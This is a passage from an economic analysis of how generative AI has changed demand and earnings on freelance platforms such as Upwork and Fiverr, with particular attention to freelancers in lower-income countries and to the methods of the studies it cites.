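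The loss of the signal probably hurts these newcomers more than most. They have no ratings, and a foreign client may not recognise their university or former employer. Galdin and Silbert estimate that clients valued an applicant from South Asia about $49 less than one from an English-speaking country who made the same bid and showed the same ability. The researchers can't tell how much of this was prejudice and how much reflected differences in quality that didn't show in their letters. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average was worth $26, enough to make up about half of the $49 gap.

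Their simulation gives the following changes in hiring when letters lose all their value:

| Freelancers | Simulated change in hiring |
| --- | --- |
| Never hired on the platform before | −6.7% |
| Low reputation | −7.5% |
| Middle reputation | −2.6% |
| High reputation | +2.2% |
| South Asia | −2.5% |
| Europe | +0.3% |
| Six English-speaking countries | +4.5% |
| All other countries | −3.1% |

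The changes in hiring by country are small compared with those by ability, but they favour richer countries. There are no separate results for newcomers from South Asia, and the "other" group includes both Kenya and the Philippines.

None of these studies measured how many newcomers from lower-income countries clients hired before and after ChatGPT. The evidence for the benefit of better English comes from an experiment with spelling and grammar help, and the evidence of harm comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert did observe that competition grew. The share of applications from people who had never won a job on the platform rose from 13% to 21%, and the average application's chance of success fell by more than half.

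A newcomer can still compete on price. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more than a quarter of applicants before ChatGPT would have paid to get the job, probably because they wanted the review. As cover letters lose their value, a first review becomes more important, and a newcomer may have to work for even less to get one.

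## What platform accounts, company spending and tests of AI on freelance jobs show

By the third quarter of 2026, Upwork and Fiverr were losing customers quickly, and clients were spending less through both platforms. AI probably explains much of the decline, because small, simple jobs declined most, but both companies also blame changes in web search. Company spending records support the AI explanation, but they don't show how many freelancers lost work or where they live.

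### Fewer customers on both platforms

In its remarks on the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported GSV of $914 million. GSV per active client rose 8% to a record $5,418, which the company presents as a sign of its move towards larger and more complex work. But the number of clients has been falling for at least two years. Upwork (2025) counted 7% fewer active clients in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and the count was lower again in the second-quarter results from Upwork (2026).

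Fiverr has lost customers faster. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that the number of active buyers fell by 25.8% in the year to September 2026, while average spending per buyer rose by 12.9%. The earlier figures in the table come from Fiverr (2025) and Fiverr (2026).

| | Upwork | Fiverr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers, September 2024 | 855,000 | 3.7 million |
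| Customers, September 2025 | 794,000 | 3.3 million |
| Customers, June 2026 | 763,000 | 2.7 million |
| Customers, September 2026 | just under 720,000 (calculated) | 2.4 million |
| Yearly spending per customer, September 2026 | $5,418 | $373 |
| Change in total spending, year to September 2026 | about −2.5% (calculated) | about −16% (calculated) |

The calculated figures are derived from the published ones. Upwork's 763,000 clients in June, at $5,230 each, give a GSV of $3.99 billion for the year to June. Subtracting the $1.95 billion from the first half of 2026 leaves $2.04 billion for the second half of 2025, or about $1.02 billion a quarter. Replacing one of those quarters with the latest quarter's $914 million and dividing the new annual total by $5,418 per client gives just under 720,000 clients. For Fiverr, a quarter fewer buyers each spending 13% more means total spending is about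 16% lower.

Quarterly figures show a sudden drop sooner than yearly totals do. Upwork's gross services volume (GSV) fell from $986 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $966 million in the second and $914 million in the third, about 10% below a typical quarter in late 2025. Fiverr's marketplace revenue, its cut of what buyers pay freelancers, fell 15.5% from a year earlier in the second quarter and 24.7% in the third. In 2025, Fiverr still reported 10.1% growth in total revenue despite losing buyers, helped by other services such as software for online shops.

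### What the higher averages hide

Average spending rises when small customers leave, even if the remaining customers spend no more. Upwork's figures suggest that this explains a large part of the increase. GSV per contract rose 9% in the third quarter of 2026. If total GSV fell by about 10%, the number of contracts must have fallen by about 18%, which is much closer to the decline in job posts that Ovcharenko counted. Contracts worth $100,000 or more grew by 7%, but they belong to a different market from the average Freelancer.com job, which is worth $334.

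Work by freelancers with AI skills grew by about $40 million (55%) from a year earlier to $112 million, or 12% of Upwork's gross services volume. All other work fell by roughly $145 million (15%), so AI work made up for a little over a quarter of the loss. In Zhu and colleagues' data from Freelancer.com, AI work replaced only one in 40 lost posts. The share is much higher on Upwork partly because AI contracts tend to be larger.

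The 55% may exaggerate the growth in demand. It is for "AI-skilled talent", which seems to count work by who does it rather than by what the client asked for. If so, a web developer in Lahore who adds AI integration to her profile and keeps all her old clients would move her whole income into the growing category. A quarter earlier, Upwork had reported growth of 22% in "AI-related work". StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, thinks this older measure undercounts AI work because clients have changed how they behave.

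Some of the remaining GSV also has little to do with freelancers bidding for jobs. Upwork's subsidiary Lifted finds and pays workers for large companies, and can act as their legal employer on a client's behalf. This service is popular in the United States and Canada, and its GSV grew by 29% in the second quarter. Such growth can raise the total without creating any work for a translator in Dhaka. Upwork's revenue is an even worse guide to freelancers' income, because it rose from 19.4% of GSV in the second quarter of 2025 to about 20.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

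Fiverr is more vulnerable because most of its business is small jobs. Fiverr's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) attributes the decline to customers adopting AI and says low-value work is shrinking faster than high-end work can grow. CTech (2026) names basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming as the weakest categories.

Projects worth at least $1,000 made up 16% of the value of Fiverr's completed projects in the year to September 2026, up from 15% in the year to June. But total twelve-month spending fell by about 9% between those dates, so the share could have risen without any growth in large projects. Growth also slowed in the two strongest categories for large projects. In July, Fiverr reported growth of 34% for programming and 25% for graphics and design. By October, according to Edgeman, both rates had fallen to the mid-teens, though the two sets of figures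 may not be measured the same way.

None of these quarterly figures is broken down by the freelancer's country. Upwork's annual report for 2025 put US freelancers' share of GSV at 25%, but a single year's share doesn't show who lost work. If GSV fell by 10% and the US share stayed at 25%, freelancers in the United States and abroad would each have lost 10%. If the US share rose to 28% with the same fall in GSV, US freelancers would have lost nothing and freelancers abroad would have lost about 14%. The total for freelancers abroad would still combine lower-income countries such as Pakistan with richer ones such as Germany.

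### Did clients stop finding the platforms?

Both companies say they are losing customers partly because of changes in web search. Someone who typed "fix Shopify order form" into Google might once have seen a link to Fiverr near the top of the results. Now they may read an AI-written answer above the links, or ask ChatGPT and never see a list of links. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told investors in October 2026 that the company had a "funnel problem", not a "talent problem". PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026) describes how the company is restructuring in response, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fiverr drops 6.4% after a Q3 earnings beat* (2026) reports that management expects steeper falls in traffic through 2027.

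The effect on freelancers depends on what the woman with the broken form does next. She may still want to hire someone and find him through a local agency or a friend. Fiverr then loses a customer, but the work still exists, though a programmer in Lahore can no longer get it. Or the AI's answer may tell her how to fix the form herself, in which case AI has replaced the freelancer. Fiverr's records would show the same missing visit in both cases, so the search explanation overlaps with the AI explanation more than Kaufman's remark suggests.

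Fiverr also has a reason to prefer the search explanation, since it can respond to lost traffic by buying advertising or connecting its site to ChatGPT, but it can't restore demand for cheap logos. Its emphasis changed quickly, as in the July letter it had blamed AI adoption first and mentioned falling traffic as a recent addition. Fiverr had lost about 400,000 buyers in the year to September 2025, well before the sharp slowdown it noticed in mid-2026, although search traffic may already have been falling by then.

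The greater loss of small jobs could mean that clients are using AI instead of freelancers, but it could also come from problems with search traffic. People with one small job are the most likely to arrive through a search engine, while a company that spends $100,000 a year already has an account. Edgeman reports that search problems also slowed the growth of large projects at Fiverr, which suggests that AI's ability to do small jobs isn't the full explanation.

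Both platforms now let clients hire from inside ChatGPT and Claude. Fiverr says that spending by first-time buyers who came from AI tools grew by about 64% in a quarter, and Upwork says that work started through its own connection for AI tools more than doubled in October. Neither gave dollar amounts with these growth figures, so the growth may have started from a very small base. So far, these customers have not made up for the ones who left.

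### Upwork's own account of which work is growing

A year before these results, Upwork's research institute was much more optimistic. Its *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) used freelancers' earnings in more than 130 categories to argue that substitution was "real, but limited and transitional". Earnings had grown by more than 5% in fields such as virtual assistance, project management, bookkeeping, contract law and graphic and presentation design. They had fallen in content writing, copywriting, market research and data extraction. The institute linked the last two declines to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, released in February 2025.

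The pattern of losses is believable, partly because it matches the job posts and partly because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own categories. The claim that the losses are "limited" is more doubtful. Upwork points out that the shrinking categories bring in a very small percentage of GSV, but that small share can support many freelancers when each job pays little. By August 2026, Upwork was telling investors that simpler work "continues to shift toward automation". By Ovcharenko's count, job posts for presentation design, which grew in 2025, fell 39% in one quarter of 2026.

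Upwork reports that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than those who don't, but it doesn't compare jobs within the same kind of work. The OpenAI analysis of Upwork data did, and found similar hourly rates. Most of the premium therefore probably reflects differences between kinds of work, such as machine learning and data entry, and a copywriter wouldn't get it by learning to use ChatGPT. Upwork also found that freelancers doing work with a substantial coding element earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022, but it doesn't compare this with inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 8% over that time, which leaves a small real gain for those who still had the jobs.

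The research also cites an October 2024 survey of 673 Upwork clients, in which 66% expressed high trust in work by freelancers using AI and only 26% trusted work by AI alone. The respondents still hired freelancers, and clients who had already replaced freelancers with ChatGPT would have been less likely to answer.

### What companies paid for instead

If changes in search were the only problem, companies that already had accounts on freelance platforms would have had no particular reason to leave. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) followed such companies. Stevens works at Ramp, which makes software that businesses use to manage cards and pay bills, so he could see how much thousands of companies paid, and to whom, between the third quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025.

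Stevens's main analysis covers companies that paid a freelance platform in both of the first two quarters of 2022 and were still spending at least $2,500 in the third quarter of 2025. It compares their payments to Upwork, Fiverr and five smaller platforms with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. Across his data, freelance platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in late 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that used a freelance platform in the second quarter of 2022 were not paying any freelance platform three years later.

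Those shares exaggerate the decline in freelance spending, because a share also shrinks when a company's total spending grows. If a start-up keeps spending $2,000 a month on freelancers while its total monthly budget grows from $20,000 to $200,000, the freelancers' share falls from 10% to 1%. In dollars, total spending on the platforms did not begin to fall steadily until 2024.

Stevens then ran a difference-in-differences analysis. He sorted the companies into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that heavy users had the most to gain from trying AI. By late 2025, the heaviest users had cut the platforms' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users and raised the AI companies' share by 0.8 points. The second-heaviest group cut its freelance share by 2 points.

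To estimate the rate of substitution, Stevens divided the rise in AI spending by the fall in freelance spending. For the heaviest users, he reports 3 cents of extra AI spending for every dollar cut from freelance platforms. For the next group, he reports 30 cents, an estimate that is statistically significant only in the final quarter. He thinks the true figure is between the two, a tenfold range. His numbers for the heaviest users are also slightly inconsistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving he claims implies 4 to 5 cents, while 3 cents would be a 33-fold saving.

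Even if these ratios are right, they measure payments rather than the full cost of replacing a freelancer. In the earlier example of the shop owner's article, the AI fee was also about 3 cents for every dollar the writer in a lower-income country charged, but including the shop owner's time raised the figure to 30 cents. Stevens acknowledges that he can't see the cost of engineers or computing for AI that companies run themselves. He also left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because he couldn't separate their AI products from the rest of what they sell.

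A more serious reason to doubt that AI caused all of the cuts is that Stevens identified heavy users by their spending in one quarter, and some companies spend heavily on freelancers only for a while. Suppose a new firm pays a freelancer to build its website in the spring of 2022. That spending puts the firm in the top group, but the website is finished by the summer, and the firm's freelance spending falls whether or not ChatGPT exists. If the firm later buys an AI subscription, as most firms have, the method would count the subscription as a cheap replacement for the web developer. The heaviest users already spent significantly more in late 2021 than in early 2022, which suggests that some of their spending was temporary in this way.

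Stevens argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted longer. Heavy users of freelancers also took up AI earlier and spent more on it. This is consistent with companies replacing freelancers with AI, but these might also have been young technology companies that try new tools early. It is also unclear how unusual they were, because the paper calls them the top quartile but also describes them as companies with at least 75% of their spending on freelance platforms, which would be very rare.

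The study shows that many established customers left the platforms, and missing search traffic can't explain that. It is weaker evidence of how many left because of AI. Stevens counted only payments to the platforms, so some companies may have started paying their freelancers directly. He had no information on where the freelancers lived. He also warns that, across the whole economy, new demand for people who set up AI systems could outweigh the cuts.

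### Whole projects and small jobs

The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI in October 2025, tests directly whether AI can do freelancers' work. The researchers collected 240 real projects from freelancers, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were about 29 hours and $630.

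An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, gets the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass, with no partial credit for unfinished work.

The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). Agents have become much more capable since then, so this result understates what they could do by late 2026. It is still useful for understanding the early losses, because clients had already been posting far fewer writing jobs for almost three years when the best agent could complete so few projects.

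The length of the projects explains much of the apparent contradiction. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, it will complete the whole project only 2.8% of the time, assuming mistakes in one step don't affect the others. On a job with a single step, such as a product description, the same agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the client can see at once whether it has. A client like the shop owner can also ask for three versions, take the best and correct it herself, whereas the index measures what an agent delivers without such help. And she may accept something slightly worse than a professional's work if it costs a dollar.

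AI's effect on a platform depends on how many of its jobs are small. For example, a platform might have 100 jobs in a month, with 60 worth $50, 30 worth $300 and 10 worth $2,000. If AI takes half of the $50 jobs and nothing else, the number of jobs falls by 30%, but spending falls by less than 5%, from $32,000 to $30,500. The number of contracts on Upwork and their total value differ in roughly this way. The share of small jobs also helps explain why Fiverr, where the typical customer spends so little, has suffered more. AI could therefore do badly on nearly every project in the index even if freelancers lost those 30 small jobs to it.

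AI can also reduce paid work on projects it can't finish. A client who still needs a developer for her online shop may have him use AI to make the product descriptions and banner images she used to buy from two other freelancers. The project would still count as one that AI can't do, but she would pay one person instead of three.

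## Are freelancers in lower-income countries hit harder?

Freelancers in lower-income countries probably suffer more from losing the same share of their work, because they tend to have less to fall back on. It is unclear whether they also lose more work than freelancers in rich countries who sell the same services. The one analysis that found a large difference has serious weaknesses, and two others at least partly contradict it.

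Freelancers in lower-income countries could be hit harder in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. Their work could be more exposed to AI, for example if a copywriter in Dhaka writes product descriptions while one in Ohio interviews executives. Even with the same exposure, they could lose more orders, for example if clients replace writers abroad first. Or the same loss could hurt them more, for example if both copywriters lost a fifth of their orders but only the one in Dhaka had to borrow to pay the rent.

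### Do they sell more exposed work?

The ILO estimates that a smaller share of jobs is at risk in poorer countries, but its national estimates mostly cover people who don't work online. For freelancers, estimated exposure depends on which services those in each country sell and how researchers score those services.

Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, compared online workers across countries and found disproportionately high exposure in countries that specialise in IT and outsourced office work. This result depends heavily on how software work is scored. Betai and Chen used GPT to score exposure, and it gave software engineering 0.94 out of 1, the second highest of 2,742 skills. Siddiq and Zhang's narrower scores give software development only 0.05, so a country whose freelancers mostly write code looks highly exposed on one scale and barely exposed on the other.

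In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) scored individual freelance tasks rather than broad occupational categories, with Kenyan freelancers in mind. The model predicts high disruption in all four kinds of work covered: writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development. But transcribers in Nairobi and Texas do much the same tasks, so high scores don't show that Kenyans are more exposed than Americans.

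The size of jobs may matter as much as the skill they require, since clients stopped posting short jobs first. If freelancers in lower-income countries do more small jobs, such as $30 articles, and fewer large ones, such as $2,000 reports, skill scores will understate their exposure. None of these studies compares job sizes by country.

### A large fall in contracts to developing countries

Betai and Chen provide the main evidence that lower-income countries lose more work for the same exposure. They presented it at a Georgetown University and World Bank conference in January 2026. Their data run from January 2022 to December 2024 and come from a large, unnamed platform where 91% of transactions cross a border. The data include almost the same number of skills as those used by Demirci and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, so all three teams may have used the same platform.

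For each skill and week, Betai and Chen measured the work that clients gave to freelancers in developing countries, a term their slides don't define. They then compared skills with higher and lower exposure before and after ChatGPT's release. The slides give the fall in the value of this work as 43% in one place and 53% in another. The difference comes from the logarithms in the analysis:

| Work going to developing countries | Estimate for an exposure of 1 | At average exposure (× 0.65) | Converted to a percentage | Reported |
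| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total value | −0.820 | −0.533 | −41% | −43% and −53% |
| Contracts | −0.608 | −0.395 | −33% | −34% |
| Clients | −0.601 | −0.391 | −32% | −34% |
| Active freelancers | −0.612 | −0.398 | −33% | −35% |

A change of −0.533 in the logarithm multiplies the value by *e* to the power of −0.533, or about 0.59, so $100 of work becomes $59, a fall of 41%. The 53% is evidently the unconverted figure. The conversion matters much less for small changes (−0.05 is a fall of 4.9%). The 43% and the other reported percentages all fit an average exposure of about 0.69, slightly higher than the 0.65 on the slide.

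The converted figures "at mean exposure" compare the average skill with a hypothetical skill that has no exposure. No real skill scores close to zero, and only 25 of the 2,742 score 0.31 or less. Compared with anthropology, which scores 0.31, the average skill lost about 18% of its contracts, which is still substantial but little more than half the headline figure.

### The exposure scores

Betai and Chen got the scores by asking GPT how well generative AI, with little human help, could do the tasks each skill requires compared with a human. They asked 100 times per skill and averaged the answers. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that GPT makes every time.

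The rankings suggest that GPT made some mistakes. Proofreading, translation and writing are near the top, as one would expect, but so are the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. MySpace, Google Wave, the old phone operating system Symbian and the programming language COBOL are among the lowest, although work with outdated products isn't especially hard for AI. GPT seems to have scored skills partly by how popular they are.

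An analysis based on logarithms can't use weeks without a contract unless the researchers adjust the numbers. With 2,742 skills and about 156 weeks, there should be roughly 428,000 observations, but the analysis of contracts has only 90,045. Betai and Chen therefore probably dropped the empty weeks, which could distort the results even if AI had no effect.

If clients cut every kind of work by 30%, web development might fall from 100 contracts a week to 70, and the analysis would record the full drop. Genealogy might go from one contract in each of 10 weeks out of 20 to one in each of 7. With the empty weeks left out, the data would show one contract a week both before and after, and genealogy would seem to have lost nothing. Because GPT gave web development a high score and genealogy a low one, a general decline would look like an effect of AI. On the site Demirci and colleagues studied,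 job posts did fall in every group of work.

The scores also make it hard to interpret how freelancers adapted. Betai and Chen found that freelancers tended to move into related skills with higher exposure scores, and took this as a sign that they were learning skills that AI complements. But if the scores partly measure popularity, freelancers may have moved to skills with more job posts.

### The null result for rich countries

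The slides describe the effect on developed countries as null but give neither the estimate nor its margin of error. A null result is informative only if the sample is large enough to detect an effect.

In Liu and colleagues' data, 92% of freelancers came from developing economies. If contracts on Betai and Chen's platform divide in the same way, freelancers in rich countries have less than a tenth as many contracts as those in developing countries. The standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, grows roughly with the square root of the reduction in sample size. It is 0.089 for contracts in developing countries, so it would be about 0.30 for those in rich countries. Even if the estimate for rich countries were zero, the margin of error at average exposure would run from a fall of 32%, almost as large as the 33% fall in developing countries, to a rise of 47%.

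Dropping weeks with no contracts would make a null result even more likely. There are so few freelancers in rich countries that, for many skills, they would have only one contract in a typical week when they had any. If demand fell, more weeks would have no contracts and be dropped, rather than being counted as a decline. Freelancers in rich countries could therefore have lost as much work as everyone else and still look unaffected.

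To show that developing countries lost more, Betai and Chen would need to estimate the difference between the two groups directly and give its margin of error. A clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in the other don't establish that the effects differ.

### Fewer contracts of higher value

In Betai and Chen's data, freelancers with average exposure who kept working won 37% fewer contracts, but each contract was worth 41% more. Multiplying the two (0.63 × 1.41) gives a fall in income of about 11%, although Betai and Chen report no statistically significant change in income.

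As with clients' average budgets, the rise may only mean that small jobs disappeared. Suppose a designer in Manila has eight $50 jobs and two $500 jobs, worth $1,400 in total. If she loses four of the small jobs to AI, she has 40% fewer jobs and earns 14% less, even though her average job is worth 43% more.

In the main results, which cover all freelancers in developing countries, total contract value fell more than the number of contracts. This suggests that the average value per contract fell by about 13% in a skill with average exposure. The higher average contract value may therefore apply only to established freelancers, though the difference could also be due to chance.

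Betai and Chen also report that the top 1% of workers gained 17 to 20 percentage points in their share of jobs or earnings. If their share of earnings rose from 20% to 38%, for example, the other 99% would see theirs fall from 80% to 62%, and would lose more than a fifth of their income even if total spending stayed the same. The slides don't show where the top 1% live. If they are mostly in India and Pakistan, the money stays in lower-income countries but reaches fewer people. Part of the increase could also be automatic, because in a skill with fewer than 100 active freelancers, the top 1% is a single person, whose share tends to rise as others leave.

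### Non-native English speakers on Upwork

A study of Upwork points in the opposite direction. Jingman Cao and Zhonglin Li of the National University of Singapore compared native and non-native English-speaking freelancers in the 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that ChatGPT's help with English would be of little use to people who were already fully fluent. According to *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025), both groups faced a declining market, but non-native speakers' total earnings rose by 5.5% relative to native speakers'. If native speakers' earnings had fallen by 10%, for example, non-native speakers' earnings would have fallen by about 5%.

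Cao and Li also ran a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with a false date. They moved everything back a year, as if ChatGPT had come out in November 2021. The test should have found nothing, but non-native speakers were already gaining:

| Non-native relative to native speakers | After ChatGPT | Placebo, one year earlier | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of jobs | +1.5% | +1.3% | 0.2 points |
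| Earnings per job | +4.0% | +2.2% | 1.8 points |
| Total earnings | +5.5% | +3.2% | 2.3 points |

If the earlier trend had continued at the same pace, ChatGPT would account for 2.3 percentage points of the 5.5% gain and almost none of the gain in jobs. The 2.3 points are uncertain because both estimates have margins of error and the trend could have sped up or slowed down for other reasons. Wong's description of ChatGPT as a "powerful accelerator" is too strong for these numbers, but Wong also reports Cao and Li's warning that they may overstate its effect.

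Being a non-native English speaker is also a poor guide to whether a freelancer lives in a lower-income country. Wong doesn't explain how Cao and Li classified people, but mentions "fluent non-native speakers", so they may have used the level of English that freelancers choose for their Upwork profiles, where "fluent" is one step below "native or bilingual". If so, a developer in Lagos or Manila could count as native and one in Munich as non-native. Classifying people by country would cause similar problems, because many people in India, Kenya and the Philippines went to school in English.

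The gains behind this average could therefore differ widely between countries. If a third of the non-native speakers lived in rich countries and gained 14.5%, while the rest gained 1%, the overall gain would still be 5.5%. Wong reports that fluent non-native speakers found more clients based in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release, but that would help a designer in Warsaw as well as one in Lahore.

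ChatGPT may also help the least fluent people least. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real prompts for writing tasks at different levels of English and gave the resulting 191,000 or so versions to 34 language models that anyone can download. The models didn't repeat spelling mistakes, but their answers reflected the vocabulary and style of the prompt, and the least fluent prompts got clearly worse answers overall. A freelancer who writes a clumsy prompt may therefore get a correctly spelled but weak proposal. In the earlier experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues, help with spelling and grammar also didn't narrow the hiring gap between newcomers from English-speaking countries and those from elsewhere.

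### US freelancers and everyone else

Qiao and colleagues compared freelancers by location within the same kind of work, which comes closer to testing whether those in lower-income countries are hit harder. They studied translators and web developers on one freelancing platform, and matched each with a construction designer who had similar experience, prices and ratings. They chose construction designers because ChatGPT could do little of their work. They then compared May to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with January to October 2023.

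After ChatGPT's release, translators took on 9% fewer jobs and earned 30% less than matched designers. Web developers took on 6% more jobs and earned 66% more.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. As in Hui and colleagues' study, most freelancers had no new work in most months, which distorts percentages based on logarithms. If eight more developers in every 100 won a $600 job each month, this would appear on the logarithmic scale as a 67% increase in average earnings. In a second analysis, Qiao and colleagues used a weighted comparison group instead of matching individuals, and estimated that translators' earnings fell by 15% and web developers' earnings rose by 23%.

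The comparison group may also be unsuitable. Of the 13 kinds of work that Qiao and colleagues tested, ten gained relative to construction design, and the number of jobs rose most in photography. ChatGPT could help a photographer write to clients, but there is no obvious reason it would help photographers more than programmers. More likely, construction design was shrinking for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, which would make other work look better than it was. In that case, translators lost more than the estimates show, and web developers gained less or nothing. This could explain why other studies found that job posts for coding fell.

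The weakness of construction design as a comparison group matters less for the difference between countries, as long as construction design declined equally in the United States and elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues found no significant difference between translators in the US and elsewhere, but this doesn't show that their losses were equal. The margin of error is wide enough that US translators could have lost no jobs or twice as many as translators elsewhere. Their earnings could have fared anywhere from about 40% worse to about 60% better.

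On the study's scale, jobs rose by about 16% for web developers in the United States and 6% for those elsewhere. The difference in jobs is statistically significant, but the difference in earnings is only marginally so. Qiao and colleagues suggest that Americans knew ChatGPT better and had better access to it, but they didn't measure who used it. AI could also have cut the hours a project needs, narrowing the labour cost gap and giving US clients less reason to hire abroad. The "elsewhere" group includes Germany and Canada, so the result shows an American advantage but not necessarily a disadvantage for lower-income countries.

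### Why the results differ

The three studies compare different groups of people and define a loss in different ways:

| | Betai and Chen | Cao and Li | Qiao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Unnamed | Upwork | Unnamed, resembles Upwork |
| Data end | December 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Groups | Developing and developed countries | Non-native and native speakers | United States and everywhere else |
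| Comparison | More and less exposed skills | The two language groups | Translators or web developers and construction designers |
| Outcome | All contracts in a skill | Freelancers' jobs and earnings | Jobs and earnings of freelancers active before November 2022 |
| Result | Large fall in developing countries, null in developed ones | Non-native speakers did slightly better | No clear difference in translation, larger US gain in web development |

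Betai and Chen's result and Cao and Li's could both be true, because one compares skills while the other compares people who may sell different skills. In the following example, each group starts with 100 jobs:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing jobs | 80, lose 20% | 20, lose 30% |
| Design jobs | 20, lose none | 80, lose 5% |
| Total jobs lost | 16 | 10 |

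Non-native speakers lose a larger share of both kinds of work but fewer jobs overall, because they do less writing. In this case, they are less exposed but lose more at the same level of exposure. Cao and Li's comparison could produce this pattern unless they compared people who sell the same services, and Wong doesn't say that they did.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Qiao and colleagues included only people who had already found work before November 2022, while Betai and Chen counted all contracts in a skill, including those won by newcomers. If the main damage in lower-income countries is that new freelancers can't get started, only Betai and Chen's data would reflect it.

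Upwork's more recent contracts hint that work may be shifting towards lower-income countries. By early 2026, clients seemed to be increasingly choosing cheaper freelancers for work exposed to generative AI. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, freelancers with above-average rates were hardly more likely than others to have strong skill signals (a correlation of 0.07), so high rates must reflect something else. Location is an obvious candidate, but Siddiq and Zhang didn't test whether the work moved between countries.

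The evidence doesn't show that freelancers in lower-income countries generally lose more work than others with the same exposure to AI. The strongest evidence that they do is from web development, where US freelancers seem to have gained more in 2023 than those in the rest of the world, but that group includes other rich countries. None of the three studies covers 2025 or 2026, when AI became much better at coding and Upwork and Fiverr quickly lost customers.

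### What the same loss costs

There is a stronger case that the same loss does more harm in lower-income countries, although it depends more on what is known about freelancers' circumstances than on measurements of the harm. Liu and colleagues estimated that freelancers who earned anything on the site they studied made an average of $493 a month there. Those who had relied on exposed work and stayed in it lost 20.8% of their earnings, according to the study, but that figure appears to be an unconverted logarithm. The converted loss would be 19%, or about $1,110 a year for someone with average earnings on the site. That is 16% of average income per person in developing economies. The income average includes richer countries such as China and Brazil, so the share would be larger in Pakistan or Bangladesh.

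Freelancers who moved into programming had no statistically significant loss. However, they may have been more capable to begin with, since most of them had good ratings or past earnings.

A percentage loss hurts more when basic expenses take up most of a person's income. The figures below are invented, except that the income in Dhaka is close to Liu and colleagues' average:

| Per month | Freelancer in Ohio | Freelancer in Dhaka |
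| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from the platform | $4,000 | $500 |
| Rent, food and other essentials | $3,000 | $420 |
| Left over | $1,000 | $80 |
| Left over after a 20% loss | $200 | −$20 |

The freelancer in Ohio loses $800 but can still pay her bills. The one in Dhaka loses $100 and has to use savings, borrow or cut back on essentials. In Datta and Chen's survey, only about a third of online gig workers in Indonesia had emergency savings, and many of the rest would be in financial trouble within weeks.

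The gap in safety nets between the two countries is smaller for freelancers than for employees, because self-employed people in the United States generally can't claim regular unemployment insurance either. The freelancer in Ohio still has advantages, including public food assistance if her income falls far enough and a better chance of finding a salaried job. In a country where most work is informal, someone who loses a $500 freelance income may have to take a job that pays a fraction of that.

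Dependence on the platform matters as much as location. A full-time freelancer in Ohio may be hit harder than a student in Dhaka who translates at weekends. If a household lives entirely on freelance work, a 20% loss of orders cuts its income by 20%. If freelancing brings in only a fifth of the household's income, the same loss cuts its total income by 4%. Two-thirds of the people Datta and Chen surveyed had another main occupation, so the damage would be modest for many of them.

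Successful freelancers in lower-income countries may also be better off than their neighbours. Foreign clients pay them in dollars, often well above local rates, so a 20% drop in earnings could take someone from a comfortable income to an ordinary one without leaving them poor. The harm is greatest for people with low platform earnings and no other income, and country averages don't show how many of them there are.

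Latif's model scores disruption (how much AI changes the work) separately from vulnerability (the risk to a freelancer's livelihood). Vulnerability scores are lower than disruption scores in all four kinds of work, partly because AI saves time on unpaid tasks such as writing proposals. Freelancers spend many hours on these tasks, and finishing a proposal in five minutes instead of 30 leaves more time for paid work.

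This probably makes freelancers look safer than they are. Saving time earns them money only if they can find more paid work to fill it. If everyone writes proposals faster, freelancers may send more of them, as they did on Freelancer.com, where applications per job doubled. Each proposal is then less likely to succeed, and they spend some of the saved time on extra proposals that fail.

### The cost of keeping up

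AI subscriptions also cost freelancers in lower-income countries a larger share of their income. A $20 monthly subscription is 4% of the $493 average earnings that Liu and colleagues report, but 0.5% of the $4,000 that the freelancer in Ohio earned.

Many people manage without a subscription. At Middlebury, a US college, only 11.4% of students who used AI paid for it, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). But free versions have lower usage limits and less access to the best models, which matters more to a freelancer competing for work than to a student writing an essay.

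Internet access adds to the cost. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that one gigabyte of mobile data cost about 5% of average monthly income per person across Africa in 2023. The UN Broadband Commission's target is 2%.

A chatbot's text answers use very little data, however. For Sierra Leone, *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) compared the cost of loading ordinary web pages with the cost of getting answers from AI, including the computing:

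| Cost per thousand | Sierra Leone |
| --- | --- |
| Web pages | $2.41 |
| AI answers, early 2022 | $30.70 |
| AI answers, 2023 | $2.38 |
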